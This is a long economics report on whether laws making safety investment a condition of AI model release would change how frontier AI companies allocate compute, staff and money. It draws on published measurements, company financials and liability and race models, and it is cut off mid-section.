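# Would Mandatory Safety Investment Before Release Change How AI Companies Spend Their Money?

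## The kinds of safety rule and what AI companies spend on safety now

Companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, divide their money, computing power and staff mainly among serving customers, capability research and safety work. Capability research aims to make models able to do more, and includes training new ones. Safety work means finding, reducing and monitoring the harm a model could do. Some proposed laws would forbid a company to put a model on the market until it had spent money on safety or shown that the model was safe. Would such a rule move resources toward safety, and if so, how much and from which other use?

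### Four kinds of rule

People who argue about mandatory safety investment often have different rules in mind, and the rules act on a budget in different ways.

- A spending floor obliges a company to put at least a set amount, or a set share of its budget, into safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes one from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development: a minimum share of compute (the processing power of AI chips) for "transparent" safety research.
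- A process requirement obliges a company to carry out certain tests or procedures, whatever they show. An AI example would be a duty to test every new model for the help it could give to someone building a biological weapon, and to file the results with a regulator.
- An outcome standard sets a level of safety and leaves the company to find its own way there. The AI Futures Project has proposed one of these too, in the form of a monthly ceiling on risk.
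- A disclosure duty obliges a company to publish what it does. Several recent US state laws require AI companies to describe their safety practices in public, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes.

Only some of these rules are release conditions, which keep a model off the market until the company has met them. A process requirement is a release condition if the company must run the tests before launch. The company then meets it by running the tests, even if the results are bad. An outcome standard is a release condition if a regulator can refuse the launch. Some outcome standards aren't tied to release. For example, a monthly ceiling on risk applies to everything the company does in that month, whether or not it releases anything. A spending floor usually covers a quarter or a year, so a company that falls short might owe a fine while its models stay on sale. A legislature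 could tie the floor to release, but would then have to decide which spending counts toward which model. A disclosure duty seldom delays a launch for longer than it takes to write the document.

A spending floor guarantees that companies spend a minimum amount on safety, but not that their models become safer. An outcome standard requires a level of safety but leaves the cost uncertain, and a company that finds a cheap way to reach that level could end up spending less than it did before. A law could therefore produce safer models or bigger safety budgets without producing both.

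These rules change what a company does only if they are binding, meaning that they require more than the company would have done anyway. A company that already runs the required tests would only have to complete the paperwork. To tell whether a rule would be binding, we need to know what companies spend on safety now, which is hard to find out.

### Dollars, chips and people

Safety's share of a company's effort differs depending on whether it is measured in dollars, compute or staff, because capability research and safety research use different mixes of chips and people. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes an enormous amount of compute and relatively few people, while much safety research consists of a small team studying an existing model. So a company could have 10% of its researchers working on safety but use only 5% of its research chips for it. Safety's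 share of dollars would fall in between, since dollars pay for both chips and people.

The firmest public figure appears to be for compute, and it comes from a single company, Anthropic, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026. The measurements were meant to help the leading model makers coordinate a slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a few days earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). They cover how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and where the company's compute goes.

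Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent that week. The two categories may overlap, since an AI agent can run a safety experiment.

The estimate covers only the computing power used for research and development in one week. It excludes salaries and the chips that served customers. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not directly show how much effort goes into safety. This point is convenient for the company, but it seems correct, because fifty people reading a model's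 outputs for signs of deception might use very little compute.

Anthropic's reason for counting compute, which Wheatley quotes, is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outside inspector can check what a data center is running more easily than what a researcher is thinking about. But safety's share looks smallest when measured by compute, so anyone who writes a spending floor will have to choose between a share that inspectors can verify and one that reflects the work.

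One week is also a short sample. Safety's share would be lower during a large training run than between runs, even if the amount of safety work stayed the same. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company.

Anthropic runs one system that checks the actions of AI agents before they take effect and another that reviews them afterwards. IT之家 reports that the first system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002 percent of them, and that the second flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to human reviewers. This monitoring is safety spending by any ordinary definition, and it uses a lot of chips and very few people. It also grows with the number of agents at work, so the rule of thumb that safety needs little compute may become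 less accurate as companies hand more of their work to agents.

Much work makes a model both safer and more useful, so a company under a spending floor would have a reason to relabel existing work as "safety" without changing it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that would resist such relabeling. They wanted to limit capability research, so they preferred to err by classing too much as capability work, and they pointed out that the simplest robust definition would class everything an AI company does that way. They also treated work that uses little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a cap on capability research, but a measure of safety effort that did the same would leave out much of what it should count, namely the people doing the work.

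### What the companies' accounts contain

Company accounts are the obvious place to look for a dollar figure on safety spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has broken down spending at the three model makers it could find enough data on: Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The amounts below are in millions of US dollars, with the share of total expenses in brackets.

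| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research and development compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with all other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | in the line above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

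The table has no row for safety. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed financial documents to sell shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI used these documents to separate spending on chips from salaries, but did not break the spending down further. The Anthropic column is weaker evidence because it relies on press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections from December 2025. Epoch AI calculated the cost of serving users from a reported profit margin and counted what was left over as staff costs. It calls the Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative."

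Anthropic later filed its own prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement under the Securities Act of 1933* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, ahead of a planned sale of shares. The cover describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty does not require the company to spend any particular amount on that purpose.

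The prospectus probably does not report safety as a separate cost, though a figure could appear in the notes to the accounts. Gan, an economist who needed figures for how a leading AI company divides its compute, took the share of paying customers from the prospectus but the safety share from the September measurements, although the accounts would have been a better source. Gan also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, with no separate category for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

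Gan was able to work out from the prospectus that compute for paying customers made up at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, combines research, internal use and free users, and includes some safety work. For OpenAI, Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

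If research took between 60 and 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, then 6 percent of research compute is about 4 percent of all its compute. Gan's model assumes that safety gets 5 percent of all compute, slightly more than the single week of data supports.

### A total that keeps moving

The total spending from which any safety share is calculated has been growing very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's has been tripling each year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis.

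This growth makes it easy to misread the effect of a law, which should be measured against what the company would have spent without it. Suppose a safety rule took effect at the start of a year in which Anthropic's compute quadrupled and its safety compute doubled. A supporter of the rule could report that safety spending had doubled, and a critic could report that safety's share had halved, but neither figure would show that the rule had any effect. If Anthropic had held safety's share constant without the law, its safety compute would have quadrupled.

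Companies also commit to compute long before they use it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Gan notes that most of the company's compute comes under multi-year contracts. In the short run, a new safety rule would therefore mainly reallocate chips that the company has already agreed to pay for. Extra compute for safety would have to come from capability research or from serving customers.

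### Counting people and papers

There is less evidence on staffing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that everyone doing safety work at the companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Olson called the investment in these roles a "rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems.

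The comparison sets the cost of people in safety roles against all the money spent on capability research, most of which buys chips. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if safety researchers made up a respectable part of the research staff. A headcount also depends on who is counted. An engineer who spends two days a week building filters against misuse may not have a safety title, while a policy adviser with one may do no research. The estimate is good evidence that the number of specialists is small, but much weaker evidence about their share. Job advertisements might eventually give a better count. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of those from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs.

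Published research is another possible sign of how much effort companies put into safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, up to 2025. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the item concerned safety, and Finke fitted a trend for each company. OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling, the reverse of what the companies' reputations would suggest.

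Finke's count is very weak evidence about spending, and Finke does not claim that it ranks budgets. The method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's work by twenty people. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do. One commenter pointed out that the count had missed many safety results that Anthropic publishes on a separate site, which could explain some of the apparent decline. Another objected that AI companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so the count leaves out the largest part of capability work. DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers its safety share regardless of how much safety work it does. Some of these errors make the safety share look too low and others make it look too high, and nobody knows how large they are.

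### Turning 6 percent into dollars

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025. Six percent of that is $246 million, or about 2.5 percent of the company's total expenses. It would be wrong to call this Anthropic's safety budget for several reasons, some of which make the figure too high and others too low.

The first calculation applies the 6 percent from a week in July 2026 to the $4.1 billion from 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion. If research used 60 to 73 percent of that, 6 percent of the research spending would be about $360 million to $440 million for the quarter, which is more than the first calculation gave for a whole year.

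The total also leaves out salaries. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's staff and all other costs in 2025 at $2.9 billion. Nobody outside the company knows what share of that went to safety. If it was a tenth, it would add $290 million and more than double the total, to $536 million. The result depends heavily on the share assumed.

Research budgets also leave out some safety costs. The chips a company uses to check customers' requests for signs of misuse serve the product, so they may never be counted under research and development. Some of the cost of safety is lost revenue. A delayed launch can cost more than a research team, yet it uses no safety compute. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic by listing choices Anthropic had made for safety at a commercial cost, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed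 that these choices had been expensive but suspected that other considerations had forced several of them.

Relabelling could instead make the estimate too high. If some of the 6 percent is work that Anthropic would have done anyway to make a better product, the extra amount it spends on safety is less than $246 million. The calculation therefore covers only part of one company's safety effort, measured in one unit, and could be much too high or much too low.

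### What no company discloses

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job run on their chips and the chip-hours it uses, then publish the totals by type of use. In their sample disclosures, which use invented numbers, capability research takes 66 percent of compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. They also estimate that careful auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six points of a company's compute, the method would be accurate enough to police capability research but not safety, because the error would be larger than everything Anthropic reported for safety in July.

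No AI company appears to publish its annual safety spending in dollars, or to report both how many people work mainly on safety and how many do capability research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent. No company seems to have released the same measure, defined the same way, for two different dates, and without that outsiders cannot tell whether safety's share was rising or falling before there was any law.

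## How a company sets its safety budget and what a condition on release changes

In a simple economic model, a company that no law requires to spend on safety does so until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Expected loss is the probability of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost the company. The company stops there because another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

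### The budget of a single company

The numbers in this example are invented. A company is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident if nobody does any safety work on it. Safety spending, s, is in millions of dollars, and it lowers the probability of an accident, p(s), according to the formula

p(s) = 0.10 · exp(−s/100)

Under this formula, every $69 million spent on safety halves the remaining risk, so early spending reduces risk more than later spending. An accident would cost society $20 billion, of which the company itself can lose at most $2 billion.

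The company minimizes the sum of its safety spending and expected loss, s + 200 · exp(−s/100). The first $1 million it spends cuts its expected loss by almost $2 million. After it has spent s, the next $1 million saves it about $2 · exp(−s/100) million. That saving falls to $1 million when s = 100 · ln 2, or about $69 million, so the company stops there, with a 5% risk of an accident. Each $1 million saves society ten times as much, so for society, spending remains worthwhile until s = 100 · ln 20, or about $300 million, where the risk is 0.5%.

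| Safety spending ($ million) | Accident risk | Company's expected loss ($ million) | Company's total cost ($ million) | Society's total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 69 | 5% | 100 | 169 | 1,069 |
| 230 | 1% | 20 | 250 | 430 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 10 | 310 | 400 |

Society's total cost is $669 million higher at the company's preferred budget than at the budget that is best for society. Moving to that budget would cost the company an extra $141 million, after subtracting the reduction in its own losses.

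The company's safety budget is quite sensitive to how much it could lose, rising by $69 million each time the possible loss doubles. A company whose possible loss is below $1 billion would spend nothing, because even the first dollar spent on safety would save it less than a dollar.

The safety budget also depends on what else the company could do with the money. The calculation assumes that the company can raise or borrow whatever it needs, but most AI companies have a fixed supply of chips in the short run. If a dollar's worth of chips earns $1.50 in capability research, the last dollar spent on safety has to save $1.50 as well. The company then spends only $29 million on safety and accepts a 7.5% risk. So the more profitable capability research becomes, the less a company with scarce chips will voluntarily spend on safety.

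### Why the company stops too early

The gap between $69 million and $300 million has two possible causes. One is an externality, meaning that the harm falls on outsiders and nobody makes the company pay for it. The other is that a court orders the company to pay more than it has.

Both causes appear in a formula in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983). A firm chooses its level of care, x, to minimize x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The firm ignores any harm beyond its assets and discounts the rest by the chance that it won't be sued. In the example, a startup with $2 billion in assets that is certain to be sued would spend $69 million, and so would a company with $20 billion in assets and a one-in-ten chance of being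 sued.

The remedy depends on the cause. If lawmakers made it easier for victims to sue, the richer company would raise its spending to $300 million, while the startup would not change its spending. Shavell (1986) examined the startup's situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, using the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can lose at most $100 million, it may spend too little on making the plant safe, and it may also build a plant that nobody should build.

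Which problem is worse for an AI company probably depends on its size. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, so it could probably pay for a $20 billion accident. For a company that large, the bigger problem may be that it could escape a lawsuit, because victims of fraud or a cyberattack might never learn which model the criminals used. A small company could run out of money after a much smaller accident, and no one could pay for an accident costing trillions.

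### Adding a release condition

Now suppose that a law forbids the company to release the model unless the risk of an accident is at most 1%. The company has to spend 100 · ln 10, or about $230 million, which is $161 million more than it would have chosen. It would have chosen the same budget without the law if an accident could cost it $10 billion. A limit of 6% would change nothing, because the company already gets the risk down to 5%. (The company with scarce chips, which accepts 7.5%, would have to raise its spending from $29 million to $51 million to meet the 6% limit.)

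Under the 1% limit, the company spends the extra $161 million on safety, but its expected loss falls by $80 million. Its total cost therefore rises by $81 million, from $169 million to $250 million. The law makes a release unprofitable if its value to the company, before any safety costs, is between those two totals, so the company drops it.

Dropping such a release is usually no loss to society. If the company had chosen its own safety budget, the release would have had an expected total cost of $1,069 million and earned the company at most $250 million. Society would have benefited only if customers gained more than $800 million beyond what they paid. The law still allows some releases that society would be better off without. A release worth $300 million to the company goes ahead, although its total cost to society at 1% risk is $430 million. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a firm complying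 with a safety regulation doesn't pay for the expected harm that remains, so it still has too much incentive to engage in the risky activity.

When a company drops a release, it also cuts the safety spending planned for that release. If the company had planned ten such releases, each one it goes ahead with adds $161 million to safety spending, and each one it drops removes $69 million. Total safety spending rises unless the company drops about seven or more of the ten.

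All of this depends on how much it costs to reduce risk, which nobody knows for AI. The table below keeps the starting risk at 10% and the company's possible loss at $2 billion, and changes only the cost of reducing risk.

| Cost of halving the risk | Company's own choice | Spending needed for 1% risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | $69 million (2.5% risk) | $115 million | $46 million |
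| $69 million | $69 million (5% risk) | $230 million | $161 million |
| $139 million | nothing (10% risk) | $461 million | $461 million |

The same limit could therefore add $46 million or ten times that. It adds the most spending where safety is expensive, but the company will also drop the most releases there. If spending could remove at most half of the original risk, the company could never get the risk below 5%, and a 1% limit would amount to a ban.

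The example also assumes that a regulator can measure the risk. In practice, a regulator would see test results, and a company would look for the cheapest way to pass the tests. The extra spending improves safety only to the extent that the work needed to pass the tests also lowers the risk.

### The cost of waiting

Meeting a release condition takes time as well as money. Suppose it delays a model's release by three months, and each month of delay costs the company $100 million in profit. Suppose also that a newer model will replace this one on the same date regardless of the delay, so the company can't make up the lost profit later.

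The delay costs $300 million, more than the entire $230 million safety budget and almost twice the extra spending the law requires. The company's total cost is now $550 million, so it will drop any release worth less than that. Like other lost revenue, the $300 million would not count as safety spending.

A fixed waiting period would not change the safety budget of the releases that still go ahead. Spending more on safety wouldn't shorten the wait, so the company would still spend $230 million. But if unfinished safety work is delaying the release, each month saved is worth $100 million, and the company has a strong reason to start that work while it is still training the model. Starting early might raise the cost of the work by a fifth, or $46 million, because staff would have to repeat some tests on the finished model. That would pay for itself if it brought the release forward by more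 than two weeks.

The risk of failing a test has a similar effect. If failure means another three months of waiting, the company will want a safety margin. Spending an extra $20 million, which would lower the true risk from 1% to about 0.8%, would be worth it if it cut the chance of failing the test by more than about 5.5 percentage points. So a condition that companies can meet faster by preparing better could push safety spending above the legal minimum. Preparation won't help much if the delay comes from a queue at the regulator's office.

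### Other ways to respond

Besides spending more or dropping the release, a company could sell a less capable model. If the weaker model started with a 4% risk instead of 10%, reducing the risk to 1% would cost about $139 million instead of $230 million. The company would choose this if the missing abilities were worth less than $92 million to it. Society would get the safety the law called for, but the company's safety budget would rise by less.

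The company could also keep the model for its own use, for example to write code or do research. This could save it the whole cost of compliance, because a condition on release doesn't apply to a model the company never releases. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that someone could still steal or accidentally release a model judged too dangerous to deploy, and argues that governments should step in before companies develop such systems. In the example, internal use would be the worst outcome for the safety budget if the company did only the safety work that protected itself.

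A third option is to release the model only in other countries. If leaving the regulated country would not reduce the company's possible losses, complying costs it an extra $81 million, so it would leave only if that market were worth less than that. If the condition delayed the launch everywhere, the threshold would rise to $381 million. Quite strict conditions would probably keep few releases out of a large market but many out of a small one. An accident abroad could still harm people in the country the company left, for example if criminals used the model to attack their computers.

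### Paying for harm or asking permission

Besides requiring approval before sale, the law could raise the company's $69 million safety budget by making it liable for harm after it happens. The company would then decide how much to spend on safety. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that should determine the choice between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

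Liability works better than a limit when the company knows more than the regulator. A regulator who can't tell models apart has to apply the same 1% limit to all of them. For a model that could do only $2 billion of harm, all of which the company would pay for, the right budget is the $69 million the company would choose anyway. The limit would make it spend another $161 million to prevent $80 million of expected harm.

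In a 1983 numerical example by Shavell, different parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator couldn't tell them apart. Liability worked better than a uniform standard when each party had $80,000 in assets and faced a 90% chance of a suit, but the standard worked better when each had $60,000 and the chance was 50%. In the first situation, using both worked better still. The regulator could lower the required spending from $86 to $70 because the threat of a suit led the more dangerous parties to do more than the minimum.

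The calculations so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell showed in 1986 that such a rule can produce the right level of care even when a company couldn't pay for all the harm. If courts treated $300 million as proper care, a company that spent that much would owe nothing. A company with only $2 billion to lose would still prefer to spend $69 million and risk liability, at a total expected cost of $169 million. But a company with more than about $7.4 billion to lose would spend the full $300 million, compared with only $200 million under strict liability for a company with $7.4 billion to lose.

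Compulsory insurance is another remedy for companies that can't pay. If the company had to insure against the full $20 billion, and the insurer could see its safety work and set the premium correctly, the company would choose to spend $300 million. If the insurer couldn't see the work, the premium would be the same whatever the company did, and the company would spend nothing. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, added that such requirements can keep out companies with few assets even where it would be better to let them operate. Insurers may also be unwilling to provide the coverage. Several large ones have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies, according to Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

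Guerreiro and colleagues make a stronger case for approval, based on disagreement about the risk. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or first test it on a limited group of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. If the developer and the government agree about the risks, making the developer pay for all the harm leads to the right decisions. If the developer is more optimistic than the government, it expects to pay less than it will, and it releases too much too soon. A tax in advance could correct this, but the government would need to know what the developer believes, and developers would have a reason to misreport it.

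Suppose the company in the example would have to pay the full $20 billion but is too optimistic, believing that its model starts with a 2% risk when the true figure is 10%. It spends $139 million and thinks it has reduced the risk to 0.5%, when the true risk is still 2.5%. A 1% limit would produce a safer model than full liability does, provided the regulator measures the risk correctly.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system at once or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, this policy gives the best possible outcome even when developers can't pay for all the harm.

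There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The model measures welfare using the government's beliefs about risk, so a more optimistic developer is wrong by assumption. If the developer were right and the regulator too fearful, requiring approval would block useful products. The developer in the model also can't spend money to make its system safer. It chooses only how many people get the system and at what price. The model therefore supports staged release, but it doesn't show how requiring approval would affect a safety budget.

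The conclusion has also changed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version by Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo from 2023, reported in its abstract that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough to reach the best outcome. It favored combining mandatory testing with liability, which came close to the best outcome even when developers had limited ability to pay. The change suggests that the choice between approval and liability depends on details of the model that are hard to check against reality.

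A legislature could also use approval to replace liability. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that companies that comply with safety standards set in advance should sometimes be free from lawsuits, because the fear of litigation can discourage valuable innovation. In the example, the company would spend $230 million on safety with or without the threat of a suit. Removing that threat would cut its total cost from $250 million to $230 million, so it would drop fewer releases. But a company that could lose more than $10 billion would spend more than $230 million on safety if it could be sued, so protecting it from suits would lower its safety budget to the legal minimum.

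### The value of going slowly

Delay can also have benefits, which Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it by then will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes the technology slightly more likely to be safe, so it is best to adopt it in a few industries first and speed up later. Companies adopt it too early because they consider only part of the damage.

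In their illustration, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that use it can't switch back to the old one, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage if it goes wrong.

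The longer figure depends on how heavily future output is discounted. Acemoglu and Lensman use a rate of 4% a year, and in their model the best speed of adoption falls toward zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. Growth of 3.8% is very close to that rate. They call the work a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

The illustration also shows roughly how much people learn just by waiting. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous from 20% to about 8%, but three months would lower it only to 19.8%. A three-month hold on a new AI model therefore achieves very little unless somebody uses the time to test it.

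Learning may also require people to use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work Guerreiro and colleagues summarize, has shown that faster adoption can be better if it reveals the harms and is reversible. That would favor early release to a small group over a long wait for everyone. The argument for waiting is stronger for releases that can't be undone, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.

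### How much should society spend?

The $300 million in the example is based on a hypothetical accident. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied the same reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. By this reasoning, people should give up income to reduce that risk until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety.

Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that this risk occurs only once, after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Jones values each life at $10 million, a figure that US agencies use when they write safety rules and that is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The calculation leaves out the welfare of future generations.

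With these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3% of GDP. These levels are so high because, for a person whose life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of GDP per person.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, with the extinction risk between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

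One percent of US GDP is close to $300 billion a year, about thirty times Anthropic's total expenses in 2025. No release condition could make AI companies spend that much. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, and doesn't suggest raising the money through a release condition.

The weakest part of the calculation is its estimate of how much the spending would reduce risk. Jones has no data on how much risk would be removed by spending a year's GDP, so he tries values from none of the removable risk to nearly all of it. It's also hard to see how a field with perhaps a few hundred specialists at the leading companies could quickly put hundreds of billions of dollars to good use. The calculation is a good argument that society's ideal budget could be far larger than what companies spend, but a legislature can't use it to decide what to require from any one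 company.

### Do customers already pay for safety?

A common objection to mandating safety spending is that the market already rewards it. A company whose model causes a disaster would lose lawsuits, customers, staff and investors, and a company with a good safety record can charge more. If so, the $2 billion in the example would be too low.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model, under the name Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as a real case of the limited testing that developers in their model choose without regulation. Managers may also care about the harm for its own sake. If they counted a tenth of the $18 billion in harm to outsiders as the company's own loss, they would spend about $134 million on safety and reduce the risk to 2.6%.

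But to close the whole gap, an accident would have to cost the company the full $20 billion, and the company would need to be worth at least that much. People would also have to learn which company was responsible. If they blamed AI companies in general, each company would bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

Reputation could instead affect sales before any accident. Near the best budget of $300 million, another dollar of safety saves the company only 10 cents of its own expected loss. To break even on that dollar, the company would need another 90 cents in profit from its customers. They would have to be able to tell a model with a 0.6% risk from one with a 0.5% risk, and be willing to pay more for the safer one.

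Customers have little reason to pay for safety that protects somebody else. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, buyers pay less for a system that might harm them, but harm to other people doesn't affect the price. A bank will pay for a model that keeps its data private, but it gains almost nothing if the same model refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Anthropic's strict biological safeguards came at a commercial cost because customers weren't willing to pay for them. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider buyers who overlook harm to themselves, for example because a product is habit-forming. In that case, the market doesn't reward safety that protects the buyer either.

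Business customers may demand more safety if they are liable for what they build on a model. But their demands will have little effect if every rival offers the same level of safety, because customers could not switch to a safer model.

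## How competition between AI companies affects the budget

If extra safety work delays a company's next model, the company may lose customers to rivals that launch sooner. Each company may therefore limit its safety spending because it expects the others to do the same, even if all of them would prefer to spend more.

In this invented example, companies A and B each consider a $50 million safety program. An accident at either company would hurt both, perhaps by making customers distrust AI, so each program saves each company $40 million in expected losses. If only one company runs a program, it launches later and loses $60 million in profit to its rival. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, compared with neither company running a program.

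| | B runs the program | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the program | A +30, B +30 | A −70, B +100 |
| A skips it | A +100, B −70 | A 0, B 0 |

Company A is $70 million better off skipping the program whatever Company B does, and B faces the same choice. So neither runs it, although each would gain $30 million if both did. Both companies could therefore sensibly support a law requiring the program while refusing to run it voluntarily.

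Most of that $70 million comes from lost customers. If launching later cost nothing, skipping the program would leave the company only $10 million better off, and a company that cared even slightly about harm to outsiders might run it anyway.

### More companies, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

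In a model where a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This is probably partly because a company's safety work matters most if that company wins the race to AGI, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

The model also has a critical market size. Below it, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI; above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the companies race anyway. Dziuda explains, in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race. For example, if AGI had a 60% chance of costing every company $100 billion and a 40% chance of earning the winner $100 billion, winning would be worth minus $20 billion and losing minus $60 billion. A company that expects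 somebody to build AGI would therefore rather be the winner, though all the companies would be better off if nobody built it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" with a different kind of model.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four kinds of policy can help in some circumstances:

- Mergers reduce the number of competitors.
- Regulating resources such as compute can help, but the right direction depends on the market. Extra resources always speed up AGI. With few companies they can also lower the risk, because part of them goes into safety, while above the critical size they raise it.
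- A company that can convincingly commit to more safety spending should lead its rivals to slow down too.
- A cautious public AI project could have the same effect on private companies.

A law that requires safety spending from every company would resemble the commitment, except that no company could back out. But we can't use the model to predict where the money would come from. It assumes that each company's resources go either to speed or to safety, so any increase in safety spending has to reduce spending on speed. A real company could also raise more money or serve fewer customers.

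### Racing while safety improves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about dangerous technology. They study two companies that can change their development speed at any time, from zero to a maximum of one. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no risk while the best model stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment, and the risk can grow as the gap widens.

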